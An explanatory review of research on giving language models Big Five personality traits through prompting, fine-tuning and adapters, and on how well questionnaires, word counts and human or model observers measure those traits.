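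Li and colleagues object that the description and the adjective list share many words with the inventories, which makes the comparison partly circular. A model told that it is "talkative" and "assertive" has practically seen the extraversion questions. That is a fair reason to set those prompts aside. But the plain instruction doesn't have this problem, and it still produced scores within 0.3 points of the trained models' scores at both ends of both inventories.

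Training had less consistent effects on the 8B model. On the IPIP-NEO, DPO gave a wider gap than SFT for openness but almost no gap for neuroticism, where the copy meant to be anxious scored 3.8 and the copy meant to be calm scored 3.7. On the BFI, the same two copies scored 3.5 and 1.1, so whether the neuroticism training appeared to work depended on the questionnaire.

Li and colleagues also tested whether the traits varied together as they do in people, by comparing the models' correlations with those in answers from about 619,000 people. On a scale where 0 means identical correlations and 10 means the greatest possible difference, prompting scored 2.10, DPO 2.06 and SFT 1.55. SFT came closest to the human pattern, but Li and colleagues calculated the models' correlations from the averages in their main results, so each one depends on only a handful of conditions.

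### How much the trait label contributes

Li and colleagues named the target trait and its level in every training example and in the test instructions. Training may therefore have taught the models how to respond to the label without making them more agreeable when the label is absent.

In a partial test, shown in the last two rows of the table, Li and colleagues gave the trained models ten sample replies from "people like you", in a prompt that doesn't name the trait. The gap between high and low on the IPIP-NEO fell from 3.7 to 1.8 for SFT and 1.6 for DPO. The untrained model had a gap of 1.4 with the same kind of prompt, so training added 0.4 at most. The main exception was low agreeableness, where the untrained model with sample replies scored 2.1 on the IPIP-NEO and the SFT model with sample replies scored 1.2.

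A long block of sample dialogue can interfere with filling in a questionnaire, so this isn't a clean test. The 8B model gave no usable answers in that condition. A better test would give each trained model the questionnaire with no persona in the prompt, but Li and colleagues' score tables don't include that result.

The questionnaire scores are good evidence that a trained model can answer in character when told which character to play. The untrained 70B model scored almost the same when given only the label, so the scores are not evidence that training changed anything else about the model.

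### Checks on generated text and reasoning

Li and colleagues also had their models reply to SODA scenarios that weren't in the training data, and used the Facebook classifier to judge whether the replies showed the intended trait. DPO did significantly better than the other methods, while SFT did about as well as prompting. DPO therefore seems to have changed how the models write, at least when the prompt names the trait. But the classifier and the expert models that shaped the training dialogues were trained on the same Facebook posts, so its scores may reflect features of that dataset as much as the trait itself.

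They also gave the models standard reasoning tests. The largest difference was on GSM8K, a set of school-level math problems. The 70B model solved 91.0% of them after DPO training for low neuroticism and 15.2% after DPO training for high neuroticism. The untrained model solved 80.6% with no persona.

A drop that large is a change in behavior, but training doesn't explain most of it. A plain instruction to be high in neuroticism cut the untrained model's score to 26.0%. The SFT model scored 76.0% under the same target, so SFT reduced the persona's effect on the score. Li and colleagues note that high conscientiousness and agreeableness, and low extraversion and neuroticism, went with better reasoning overall, which partly matches research on people. A simpler possibility is that a model told to be an anxious person plays someone who panics over math.

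### Reproducing a whole profile

Li and colleagues set one trait at a time, but a person has a level of all five. In *Evaluation Drift in LLM Personality Induction*, Rajput, Song and colleagues (2026) tested whether training could reproduce a full five-trait profile. They used 2,467 essays, averaging about 770 words, whose writers were each labeled high or low on every trait, which gives 32 possible profiles.

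The five trained models were Gemma-2-2B, Llama 3.2 3B, Gemma-7B, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-3.5, all small or old by current standards. In SFT, a model received a profile and learned to write the essay written by a person with that profile. The four open models were also trained with DPO and ORPO, a related method that combines SFT with a penalty on the rejected text and needs no copy of the starting model for comparison. The rejected text was an essay by someone with a different profile. Unlike the paired replies in BIG5-CHAT, the two essays also differ in topic, events and writing ability, so the training signal contains much more than personality. A second version of the training added questionnaire items and answers to the prompts.

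Rajput and colleagues had each model write an essay in character and then answer IPIP-NEO items. They counted a profile as reproduced only if all five trait scores fell on the correct side of 3. The standard versions of the trained models reproduced at most 2 of the 32 profiles. The best result in the study was 3 of 32 (9.4%), which Gemma-7B reached without trait training. Versions of Llama 3.1 8B with their safety restrictions removed also reproduced 3, both with and without the training.

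Random guessing would match 1 of the 32 profiles on average, and 3 or more about 8% of the time. A model that always gave the same answers regardless of its instructions would match exactly one, because the test includes each possible profile once. Of the 26 combinations of standard model and training method, 15 matched exactly one profile.

Matching a whole profile is much harder than matching one trait. If a model matches each trait 70% of the time, and its errors are independent across traits, it matches all five only 0.7⁵ = 17% of the time, or about 5 profiles in 32. At 60% per trait, it matches 8%, or 2 to 3 profiles. To match half of the profiles, it would need about 87% accuracy on every trait.

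Rajput and colleagues conclude that earlier work, which reported 60% to 80% accuracy on single traits, overstated its success. This criticism holds for any claim to have given a model a complete personality. It is less convincing for someone who only wants a more agreeable model, because counting only exact matches can hide progress on individual traits. A model that got four of five traits right in every profile would be 80% accurate on traits but would reproduce no complete profile.

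They attribute the failure to the essays, which contain too few clues about personality, and Li and colleagues' weak classifier results on student essays support this. But the essays can't be the whole explanation, because the test prompt states the target profile, telling the model to answer "as if you are positive in openness" and likewise for the other traits. A model that understood the instruction could pass without having learned anything from the essays. The small models may have had trouble following five traits at once, or using the answer scale, which ran from 1 for "very much like me" to 5 for "not like me at all", the reverse of the usual order.

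Safety training was another possible explanation, since it might stop a model from presenting itself as disagreeable. Rajput and colleagues repeated the experiment with unrestricted versions of three models and found no significant improvement.

### Stable answers and accurate answers

In the same experiment, training did make the answers less variable. Rajput and colleagues asked the questions in three formats, with numbers, phrases or letters as the answer options. In the four models for which they report figures, all trained with SFT, the variance of the answers fell by roughly 15% to 33%. For example, GPT-3.5's variance in the numeric format fell from 1.80 to 1.23 after training on essays alone.

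A model can give similar answers each time without being accurate, meaning that its answers fit its target. Li and colleagues' untrained 8B model was very stable on the BFI, averaging 3.0 on four of the five traits with almost no variation between runs. Its answers contained no information about personality because it had defaulted to the middle of the scale.

Lower variance isn't clearly an improvement here, because Rajput and colleagues calculated it across the 32 target profiles. A model that played every profile perfectly should have high variance. If it answered 5 to an item for the 16 profiles high on that trait and 1 for the other 16, the variance would be 4. The fall from 1.80 to 1.23 could mean that the model became less sensitive to irrelevant details, or that it became worse at telling the profiles apart. The low number of matches makes the second explanation hard to rule out.

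A better measure of stability would hold the profile fixed and change only the wording. Rajput and colleagues did this for GPT-3.5 with one profile, high on all five traits, and again found less variation after training. This supports their claim, but only for that model and profile.

### Question order and wording

Scores also move when only the presentation of the questionnaire changes. In *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, Tosato, Helbling and colleagues gave the BFI and a questionnaire about manipulative and callous traits to 25 open models with 1 to 685 billion parameters. They put the questions in 250 random orders and wrote 100 rewordings of each question. None of the models had trait training, though some runs used persona prompts. In the main tests, they turned off random sampling so that differences between runs would come from the presentation.

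Larger models gave more consistent answers, but even those with more than 400 billion parameters had standard deviations above 0.3 points on a single question when the question order changed. Order matters because earlier questions and answers stay in the conversation and affect later answers. Keeping that history made models under 50 billion parameters less consistent and the four larger models more consistent. Rewording the questions, by contrast, clearly increased variation only in the larger models.

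Reasoning step by step before answering usually made the models' answers vary more. Tosato and colleagues suggest that a model generates a different justification each time, which leads to a different answer. Compared with the default assistant, answers varied less with a Buddhist monk persona and more with a persona with schizophrenia.

The limits of the scale may explain some of the consistency of large models. Their average scores are more extreme, and a model that nearly always answers 5 has little room to vary. The same applies to trained models. Li and colleagues report standard deviations of 0.0 to 0.2 for the trained 70B models, but many of those scores are at or near the top of the scale. They also don't report changing the order or wording when they repeated each test, so the small deviations don't show that the scores would stay the same if either changed.

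A trait score averages many questions, so a deviation of 0.3 on one question has a smaller effect on it. The 120-item IPIP-NEO has 24 questions per trait. The trait score would vary by about 0.3/√24 = 0.06 points if the deviations were independent, and by the full 0.3 if all the answers moved together. Trained models may be more or less sensitive to question order than the ones Tosato and colleagues tested, but these figures give a rough scale for reading the BIG5-CHAT results. The 3.7-point gap between DPO's high and low targets is far larger than question order could produce. The gap of 0.1 to 0.3 points between DPO and the GPT-4o description could come from question order, so a claim that training beats prompting on a questionnaire would need to hold across many orders and wordings.

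## Writing: how far the trait shows in text

Psychologists can usually tell from a few short samples of a trained model's writing whether the model is meant to be high or low on a trait. The trait is often more obvious than it would be in a person's writing. But most of these samples either resemble the training text or are the model's descriptions of itself, so they are weak evidence of how the model would behave on other tasks.

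### Counting words and guessing traits

Researchers look for a trait in text in two main ways. The first is to count words with LIWC and check whether the counts vary with the intended trait as they do in people. Agreeable bloggers use fewer anger words, for example, so a model trained for high agreeableness should use fewer than one trained for low. The second is to have an observer, which can be a person, a classifier or another language model, rate the trait from the text.

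Word counts ignore context. "I hate to see you struggling" raises the count of negative words even though it is kind. *Personality Expression Across Contexts* (2026) notes the same weakness in its personality classifier and adds a language-model rater that reads each conversation along with a description of the task.

Readers understand context, but they also expect extraverts to sound a certain way. If a model writes to that stereotype, readers will recognize the trait even if real extraverts write differently. Researchers can detect this problem by comparing the model's word counts with those of people whose questionnaire scores they know.

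### Setting a trait by number

In *PsychAdapter*, Vu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained small add-ons for GPT-2 Large, Gemma-2B and Llama 3 8B that let a user set each Big Five trait with a number. Zero is average, and +3 is roughly three standard deviations above average. For example, a user would enter (0, 0, 3, 0, 0) to request text by someone very extraverted but average in the other traits.

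A language model processes text in a stack of layers, and at each layer every token has an internal vector that later tokens can draw on. PsychAdapter places a dummy token before the text. At every layer l except the last, a learned matrix W_l turns the five trait scores p into a vector for that token:

h_l = p × W_l.

Every later word can depend on this vector, so the scores influence the whole text without taking up space in the prompt. In Gemma-2B, the matrices add only 55,296 numbers to the model's roughly 2 billion. Vu and colleagues also trained low-rank adapters on the model's existing weights, so the method counts as trait fine-tuning. But one trained model covers every trait level, and the user still has to supply the target each time, much as Li and colleagues named the trait in their test instructions.

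Vu and colleagues trained PsychAdapter on 500,000 tweets and the opening words of 681,288 blog posts. They had no questionnaire scores for the writers, so they built a model to estimate a person's Big Five scores from how much they write about each of 2,000 topics, using data from people who had supplied both writing and questionnaire answers. They applied this model to each post separately, and trained PsychAdapter to reproduce the post given its estimated scores. An "agreeable" post in this training data is therefore one about the topics that agreeable people tend to write about.

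To test the result, two psychologists with doctorates read three groups of five samples, generated at −3, 0 and +3 on one trait, and matched each group to its level. Over ten rounds per trait, they averaged 87.3% correct, compared with the 33.3% expected from guessing. When every sample began with "I like to", their accuracy was 91.0%. The extraverted samples mention parties and drinking with friends, while the introverted ones mention books and computer games.

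This is good evidence that training changed what the models write, but the test was fairly easy. The psychologists judged one trait at a time, so they never had to tell low agreeableness from high neuroticism. That could be hard, because the published samples for low agreeableness and for low life satisfaction, which Vu and colleagues also trained, both include complaints that begin "i hate when people talk to". The 91.0% also comes from self-reports, in which the model describes its tastes in its own words, and these don't show that it would act on those tastes.

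Accuracy was lower with five levels instead of three and Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the rater, at between 68% and 77%, compared with 20% for guessing. Claude had agreed with the psychologists about as well as they agreed with each other, although it tended not to recognize a preference for solitary activities as a sign of introversion.

On the three-level test, again with Claude as the rater, GPT-2 Large scored 98.7% and Llama 3 8B scored 97.3%. GPT-2 can't follow instructions, so expressing a trait well enough to pass this test seems to take little more than choosing the right topics and words.

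Training beat prompting on the five-level test with Gemma-2B, where PsychAdapter scored 77% and prompting scored 53%. A 2-billion-parameter model is poor at following persona prompts, so the advantage may not hold for larger models. Vu and colleagues tested none above 8 billion parameters.

### Why the traits are so easy to recognize

Part of the explanation is that the psychologists compared extremes. On a bell curve, only about 1 person in 740 scores more than 3 standard deviations above average. In the blog study described earlier, agreeableness correlated with anger words at −0.23. At that correlation, if one blogger is 1 standard deviation above average in agreeableness and another is 1 below, the less agreeable one would use more anger words about 63% of the time. If they are 3 above and 3 below, the figure would rise to 84% with the same correlation.

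But those bloggers wrote about 115,000 words each, while the psychologists read only five samples per level. If the samples were about as long as the training posts, the psychologists read roughly 70 to 180 words per level. For a trait to show in so little text, its markers must be much denser than in ordinary writing.

This is probably partly because Vu and colleagues labeled the training posts with a model that scored each one separately. A post got a very high extraversion score only if its few words were full of parties and friends. Real extraverts also write about the weather and broken computers, but those posts got lower scores. One of the published samples for low extraversion reads "the weather in my city is so nice today". If a trait is a distribution of momentary states, as Fleeson proposed, then PsychAdapter at +3 produces the far end of an extravert's distribution every time.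 The trait is easy to recognize in this text because the ordinary posts are missing.

Prompted models can also write text that shows traits unusually clearly. *Stories of Your Life as Others* (2026) gave language models the psychometric profiles of real people and had them write life stories. A separate model then inferred trait scores from the stories, and these matched the original scores almost as closely as people's scores match when they take the same test twice. Further experiments, in which models matched masked stories to profiles, suggested that the signal came from personality rather than biographical details or memorized questionnaire items. Word counts from human writing reveal far less about personality. The comparison is loose, since a life story reveals more than most writing and a language model picks up more than word counts do. Still, the close match may mean that the generated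 text expresses traits more consistently than a person would.

### Stories by 320 personas

*PersonaLLM* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), an early experiment with prompted models, used both word counts and readers to look for traits in the text. It gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 one-line personas such as "You are a character who is" extroverted, agreeable, conscientious, neurotic and closed to experience. It ran each of the 32 possible profiles ten times, for 320 personas per model. Each persona filled in the BFI and wrote a personal story of about 800 words, with instructions not to mention its traits.

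A word-list check still found explicit trait words in 97% of the GPT-3.5 stories and 32% of the GPT-4 stories. Phrases such as "as an extrovert" reveal the trait, so Jiang and colleagues gave readers only GPT-4 stories without explicit trait words.

The word-count analysis correlated 81 LIWC measures in the stories with the assigned traits and compared the results with those from student essays whose writers had rated their own personalities. The table shows how many of the significant correlations in the essays also appeared in the stories.

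| Trait | Significant in human essays | Also in GPT-3.5 stories | Also in GPT-4 stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 18 | 16 | 10 |
| Agreeableness | 23 | 16 | 13 |
| Conscientiousness | 31 | 1 | 11 |
| Neuroticism | 27 | 7 | 15 |
| Openness | 36 | 2 | 17 |

In total, GPT-4 reproduced 66 of the 135 human correlations and GPT-3.5 reproduced 42. GPT-3.5's results for conscientiousness and openness are about what chance would produce at the 5% significance threshold. Its neurotic personas also used fewer sadness words, the opposite of what one would expect.

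The stories also showed patterns that the students' essays did not. For example, conscientious personas used more achievement words. Jiang and colleagues suggest that models express their assigned traits more strongly than people express their own. That may be true, but conscientious bloggers also used more achievement words. The essays were streams of consciousness, the stories had a plot, and the blogs were public, so whether a marker looks exaggerated depends partly on which human text it is compared with.

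Five people then read each of 32 stories, one per profile, and guessed the writer's traits. Those who didn't know that the author was an AI were right 68% of the time about extraversion, 51% about agreeableness, and near 50% about the other three traits. The readers' majority guess was more accurate, at 84% for extraversion and 69% for agreeableness. With only 32 stories, the 95% confidence interval for that 69% runs from about 51% to 82%. GPT-4 identified extraversion correctly in 97% of the stories, but it had also written them.

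Other readers, who knew that an AI had written the stories, identified the personas' traits less accurately, with accuracy falling by more than 10% on some traits. The correlation between readers' ratings of extraversion and the personas' BFI scores fell from 0.64 to 0.42, and the correlation for openness was no longer significant. These readers also found the stories less personal, but rated them about as readable and believable. Both groups read the same stories, so the drop came from the readers. A trait rating partly measures what readers are willing to believe about the author, so a trained personality may come across more weakly than a company's tests suggested if the company tells users they are talking to an AI.

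*LLM Agents in Interaction* (2024) also asked personas for an 800-word personal story, and describes counting its words as an implicit personality test, unlike the explicit questionnaire. But a personal story is still about the writer, so it is closer to self-report than the word "implicit" suggests. When an extraverted persona invents a party that it enjoyed, it describes an extravert's behavior rather than behaving like one.

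### When the tone changes but the advice doesn't

Example text mostly teaches a model a manner of speaking, so a trained model should at least be able to write similar text in the right style. PsychAdapter was trained on social media posts and its raters also judged social media posts, so the ratings tested little more than that. Li and colleagues' test of generated dialogue had the same limitation.

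Vu and colleagues went somewhat further by having the Llama 3 version complete openings such as "relationships" and "the upcoming test". At high agreeableness it wrote that relationships "are like flowers, they need water", and at low agreeableness that they are "all lies and deceit". The trait therefore appeared on topics the user chose, at least in the samples they selected for publication, but these are still short posts that voice an opinion. They also found that the low-agreeableness model was coarse in tweets but fairly polite in blogs, so the trait's effect on tone depends on the kind of text the model is imitating.

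Such tests can miss whether the training changed the model's advice. Suppose a user asks two copies of a model whether to lend money to a brother who hasn't repaid the last loan. The copy trained for high agreeableness replies, "I'm so sorry, it's clear how much you care about him. It might be kinder to both of you to wait until he has paid back the last loan." The copy trained for low agreeableness replies, "Don't be a pushover. He gets nothing until he pays you back." Any reader could match each reply to its trait, and LIWC would count more words about caring in the first, but both copies recommend refusing the loan for now.

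Conversely, a curt reply could recommend lending the money, which would be the more generous advice. A classifier trained on word choice would probably still label the reply disagreeable.

Tone is arguably part of the trait. Agreeableness includes politeness, and a rude reply can upset someone even if its advice is sound. For a model meant to comfort people or practice conversation with them, a change in tone may be most of what the developer wants. Style should therefore count as one kind of behavior, but a change in style isn't enough to infer that other behavior has changed. To separate style from the content of the advice, a researcher could have another model restate each recommendation in neutral language, then compare the restated versions from the high and low copies.

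### When a persona changes the content

Personas can change more than tone. *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2026) took real requests in which users had assigned a chatbot a role, such as cardiologist or data scientist, and compared each with a version without the role. Both versions were run on eight models, and a simulated user continued each conversation for up to five turns. The personas were job roles given in the prompt, not personality traits, and the models had no extra training.

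A language model judged the answers against checklists written for each task. On a scale from 0 to 100, the eight models scored 76 to 93 for register (tone and vocabulary suited to the role) and 47 to 80 for reflecting the role's perspective, experience and values. Every model scored lower on perspective than on register, by 13 to 29 points. Human annotators agreed well with the judge about perspective but poorly about register, so Ji and colleagues treat the register scores as descriptive only. The gap is consistent with models taking on a role's manner of speaking more easily than its judgment, but it isn't firm evidence of this.

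The comparison with and without a role is stronger, and it suggests that personas affect more than style. Expert depth, including coverage of trade-offs and unusual cases, rose by 18 to 20 percentage points in the four Qwen3.5 models, 11 in Gemini 3 Flash and 8 in GPT-5.4. It hardly changed in Llama 3.3 70B or Claude Sonnet 4.6. The overall gain remained after Ji and colleagues adjusted for answer length.

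In one case, a user asked for a way to detect and prevent sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, in patients with brain or spinal cord injuries. Without a role in the prompt, the answer was a generic plan for a prediction model. With only "as a data scientist" added, the answer also warned against giving brain-injury patients the large amounts of fluid that are standard for sepsis. The recommendation itself differed, although this is a single example chosen for illustration.

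All eight models also followed explicit instructions less often when they had a role, by 17 to 30 percentage points. A program checked requirements such as word counts and required keywords, so this measure doesn't depend on a judge's opinion. Specific claims with no support in the conversation became more common, which Ji and colleagues attribute mainly to longer answers. About a third of 321 such failures in the largest Qwen model were statistics. An unsupported statistic makes an answer sound more expert without making it more reliable.

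These results don't transfer directly to trait training. The word "cardiologist" leads a model to use medical knowledge, which changes its answer, but no comparable body of facts goes with "agreeable". Training for agreeableness could still change which options a model recommends or how much it concedes, but neither word counts nor readers' guesses about personality would measure that.

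## Observer ratings compared with self-reports

When people talk with a chatbot and then rate its personality, their ratings usually agree only loosely with the chatbot's questionnaire answers. Agreeableness is the main exception. Of the four main studies, three used persona prompts and one compared ordinary released models, so none rated a model with trait fine-tuning. They are still useful for judging trained models because they show why self-reports and observer ratings can disagree and how either can mislead.

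### Self-ratings and observers in people

Psychologists often check a person's self-rating by asking a friend, relative or colleague to fill in the same questionnaire about them. Huang and Hadfi (2025), in *Beyond Self-Reports*, summarize this research before applying the idea to language models. They rely mostly on a 2010 meta-analysis by Connelly and Ones, which found that observers judge extraversion and conscientiousness most accurately. Neuroticism and agreeableness are harder to judge, especially for observers who don't know the person well. Family and friends are more accurate than coworkers, even though coworkers see the person often.

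On average, people rate themselves much as those close to them do. In a 2019 meta-analysis, Kim, Di Domenico and Connelly found a difference of 0.27 standard deviations or less for every Big Five trait. The two sets of ratings can still disagree about individuals, because ratings with the same mean can rank people differently.

In Simine Vazire's 2010 model of self and other knowledge, whether a person or an observer should judge a trait better depends on how visible the trait is and how much it flatters or embarrasses the person. People know their own anxiety better than observers do because much of it is private. Observers are better judges of intelligence because people are tempted to flatter themselves about it. Talkativeness is visible and fairly neutral, so people and observers judge it about equally well.

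Connelly and Ones also found that observers' ratings often predicted later performance at school and work better than self-ratings did, and that ratings from several observers predicted it better than ratings from one. Observers' ratings and self-ratings predicted first impressions about equally well.

In Vazire's account, self-reports are valuable because people have access to their private experience. A language model prompted with a persona description can base its self-report on that description instead. A fine-tuned model tested without a persona description lacks this source of information, so there is less reason to expect its self-report to be more accurate than an observer's rating.

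*Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) compares people and models more directly. People felt closer to responses to realistic scenarios when those responses expressed values or traits that matched their own questionnaire profiles. For eight models, the paper compares questionnaire profiles with the probabilities the models gave to such responses. A long and a short Big Five questionnaire ranked a model's traits similarly (average correlation 0.77), but the questionnaires agreed significantly less with the response probabilities. A questionnaire can therefore be less informative about a model than about people.

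### How users rated 500 chatbots

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLM "Self-report"?*, built 500 chatbots by prompting GPT-4o. Each prompt set one Big Five trait high or low with five adjectives, such as "extremely kind", and assigned one of five tasks: interviewing a job applicant, helping with problems in public service, giving social support, planning a trip or teaching a topic. Each chatbot did its task with one person, who then rated its personality on a 15-item questionnaire. The chatbots rated themselves on the same questionnaire and on two longer ones.

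The three self-reports correlated with each other at about 0.85. The table shows how well their average matched the users' ratings. The last column is the difference in users' ratings, on a 5-point scale, between chatbots prompted to be high on the trait and those prompted to be low, averaged over the five tasks.

| Trait | Correlation, all tasks | Lowest and highest for a single task | High–low difference users saw |
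|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 0.58 | 0.54 to 0.60 | 2.4 |
| Neuroticism | 0.33 | 0.13 to 0.49 | 1.0 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.24 | −0.03 to 0.44 | 0.6 |
| Openness | 0.23 | 0.14 to 0.33 | 0.5 |
| Extraversion | 0.20 | 0.03 to 0.40 | 0.7 |

In people, observers judge extraversion well and agreeableness less well, but here they judged agreeableness better. One likely reason is that users expect a chatbot to be polite, so they notice when it is rude. Quietness is harder to notice because even a supposedly quiet chatbot has to answer every message.

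The last column suggests that the correlations were low partly because most of the prompts made little difference that users could see. In the teaching task, users rated chatbots prompted to be high in conscientiousness 4.20 on average, and those prompted to be low 4.17. The self-reports reflected the prompts more directly, because Zou and colleagues told the chatbots to answer based on the personality descriptions in their prompts. Self-reports varied more than users' ratings on every trait except agreeableness, where the spread was equal. For most traits, prompting seems to have changed the chatbots' self-descriptions more than the behavior users noticed.

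Two features of the design probably made the agreement look worse than it was. Only 100 of the 500 chatbots had a prompt about any given trait, so for the other 400 that trait could vary only by chance or as a side effect. Each chatbot also had only one rater, and a single person's rating is noisy. The usual correction for noise is

r_corrected = r_observed / √(reliability of self-report × reliability of ratings),

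where a reliability of 1 means no random error. If one user's rating had a reliability of 0.40 and the self-report had no random error, the correlation of 0.20 for extraversion would rise to 0.32. Nobody can calculate the real figure, because no chatbot had two raters.

Zou and colleagues also asked users to rate the quality of the interaction. In travel planning, this rating correlated at 0.76 with users' ratings of the chatbot's conscientiousness and at 0.71 with their ratings of its agreeableness. None of the chatbot's self-reported traits had a correlation stronger than 0.17, positive or negative, in any task. The contrast is real but exaggerated, because the same person rated both the personality and the interaction minutes apart. A user whose travel planning went well may rate the chatbot higher on everything.

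### When the observers are also models

Human raters are slow and expensive, so Huang and Hadfi used models as observers. They used adjectives in the prompt to give each of 100 GPT-4o agents a level from 1 to 6 on every Big Five trait. Each agent then had five conversations with each of 15 other GPT-4o agents, which played friends, relatives and colleagues and rated it on 50 statements. The agent also rated itself, with the personality prompt in its input but not the conversations.

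Self-reports correlated with the assigned levels at 0.93 to 0.97. The observers' average ratings correlated with them at 0.84 to 0.86 for four traits and at 0.55 for openness. The self-report would be the better measure if the assigned level were the agent's true personality, but the agents could have matched the assigned levels this closely just by reading the prompt. Huang and Hadfi therefore needed people's ratings to decide which measure was closer to the agents' behavior.

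There are only 16 human ratings, each from a person who read five conversations and rated the agent. The table shows how well the self-reports and the model observers' ratings matched these human ratings for GPT-4o.

| Trait | Self-report and people | Model observers and people |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | −0.25 | 0.48 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| Extraversion | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| Agreeableness | 0.63 | 0.85 |
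| Neuroticism | 0.22 | 0.42 |

The experiment was repeated with Qwen2.5 and Llama 3. Across the three models, observer ratings were closer than self-reports to people's ratings in 12 of 15 comparisons. That favors observers overall, but the individual correlations are very uncertain. With 16 ratings, a correlation must exceed about 0.50 in magnitude to be statistically significant. The correlation of −0.25 for self-reported openness has a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.66 to 0.28, so it is weak evidence that self-reports rank openness in reverse order.

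Like the people, the observers had read conversations, while the self-report drew only on the prompt. Some of the observers' advantage must come from having seen the behavior. This is a good reason to use observers to measure behavior, but it doesn't show that a model is a good judge of what it reads.

Self-ratings and observer ratings differed for an agent called Ethan, who had the lowest possible level of agreeableness. He rated his own agreeableness 1.7 out of 5, while the observers' average was 3.0. In the published conversation, his mentor asks how to divide a project's resources, and Ethan suggests splitting them evenly and apologizes for not being more help. He sounds timid and unadventurous, which fits his low openness and extraversion, but he hardly sounds hostile.

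Across all the agents, observers rated the agents' agreeableness 0.91 points higher than the agents rated their own, a difference of 1.07 SD, compared with 0.26 in people. Huang and Hadfi suspect that training to please users distorts the self-reports. Ethan's case fits a simpler explanation, in which the self-report follows the prompt and the earlier training softens the behavior. People's ratings were also closer to the observers' ratings, differing from them by 0.47 points on average and from the self-reports by 1.19.

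Adding observers brought the average rating closer to the assigned levels, but the gains mostly stopped after five to seven observers. Huang and Hadfi compare this to the wisdom of crowds. But each new observer also had five new conversations with the agent, so the improvement could come from more raters, more conversations or both. To separate these effects, several observers would have to read the same conversations.

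### A questionnaire written for language models

Disagreement between self-reports and observers might arise because human questionnaires ask about things a chatbot doesn't do, such as going to parties. Contreras designed his questionnaire about chatbot habits to test this. He put each of its 300 questions to 25 released models 30 times, always in a new conversation, and found five groups of answers that varied together:

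- **Responsiveness:** adapting to the user and showing engagement
- **Deference:** staying within the request and withholding judgment
- **Guardedness:** caution and refusal of ambiguous requests
- **Boldness:** originality and confident opinions
- **Verbosity:** disclaimers, preambles and offers to continue

The models gave very consistent answers. Scores from the first 15 runs correlated with scores from the last 15 at 0.965 or higher on every factor.

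To measure behavior, Contreras had each model answer 20 ordinary user requests five times, which produced 2,500 responses. Three model judges (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) each rated every response except those from their own company's models. People rated 300 of the responses. Of the 159 people who completed the task, 151 gave usable ratings, for a total of 906 ratings and a median of 37 per model.

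The table gives correlations across the 25 models. The last column corrects the first for random error in both measures.

| Factor | Self-report and people | Self-report and judges | People and judges | Self-report and people, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.26 |
| Deference | −0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 | −0.18 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.63 | −0.18 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.55 | 0.14 |
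| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.53 | 0.71 |

With 25 models, a correlation is statistically significant only if it is above about 0.40 or below about −0.40. The test statistic, t = r√((n − 2)/(1 − r²)), has to be beyond ±2.07, which for n = 25 means r beyond ±0.396. The correlation for verbosity is about at this threshold, and the confidence interval Contreras calculated by resampling the models runs from −0.18 to 0.70. Even if the true correlation were 0.40, a sample of 25 models would reach significance only about half the time. Contreras estimates that confirming such a correlation would take around 50 models.

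A nonsignificant result for one factor therefore provides little information. The average over all five factors is more informative. It is 0.09, with a confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.18, which is consistent with a small positive relation but excludes the human figure of roughly 0.30.

Self-reports fail most clearly on guardedness, because people and judges agreed most about that trait and people's ratings of it were the most reliable, at 0.62. Claude Opus 4.6's self-report put it almost 2 SD below the average model in guardedness, but people rated it slightly above average. Llama 4 Maverick's self-report put it a little below average, but people rated it 1.9 SD above.

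Correcting for the unreliability of people's ratings changes the result for verbosity most. The reliability of those ratings was only 0.31, so even a perfect self-report could correlate with them at no more than about 0.56. The observed correlation of 0.40 is 71% of that maximum. But self-reported verbosity barely predicted how many words a model wrote (0.12). It better predicted how often a model offered further help (0.35), so it seems to reflect unrequested additions more than length.

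Some of the weak results could be due to the choice of questions and requests. Every model's self-reported deference averaged between 1.0 and 2.0 out of 5, which left little variation for the observer ratings to match. Only four of the 20 requests targeted each factor. A request for restaurant recommendations, for example, lets a model be bold but gives it little reason to be cautious. On the four requests that targeted guardedness, the correlation between observer ratings and self-reports of that factor rose to 0.35, which still wasn't significant.

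This questionnaire makes it harder to attribute the gap to human vocabulary. But comparing released models can't show whether training one of them to be more guarded would change both its self-report and its behavior.

### Why the ADHD study looks more favorable

*Stable Personas* (Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues, 2026) reports an agreement of 0.95 between human raters and model raters. This is far higher than any figure above, but it does not measure agreement between self-reports and observers.

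Seven models were prompted to play adults with high, moderate or low levels of attention deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), and each was also run with no persona. In each run, the model described a typical workday and filled in a 12-item ADHD scale, scored from 0 to 36. Three model raters, which weren't shown the persona prompt, read the description and filled in the observer version of the same scale. The table shows average scores over 3,473 runs.

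| Persona | Self-report | Model raters |
|---|---|---|
| High ADHD | 29.0 | 20.0 |
| Moderate ADHD | 18.5 | 15.6 |
| Low ADHD | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| None | 14.7 | 2.2 |

Five psychologists also rated 20 of the descriptions. The intraclass correlation (ICC) between their average ratings and the model raters' was 0.95. An ICC equals 1 when two sets of scores are identical. Because there were so few descriptions, the confidence interval is wide, from 0.57 to 0.99.

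The 20 descriptions also came from very different personas, which makes a high ICC easier to reach. The ICC is roughly the variance between descriptions divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of the rating errors. Based on the model raters' averages for each persona, the 20 descriptions would have an SD of about 8.5 points. If rating errors had an SD of 2, the ICC would be 8.5²/(8.5² + 2²), or 0.95. Among high-ADHD descriptions alone, with an SD of about 2.7, the same errors would give an ICC of 0.65. Raters who can tell severe ADHD from none may therefore still disagree about which of the severe cases are worse.

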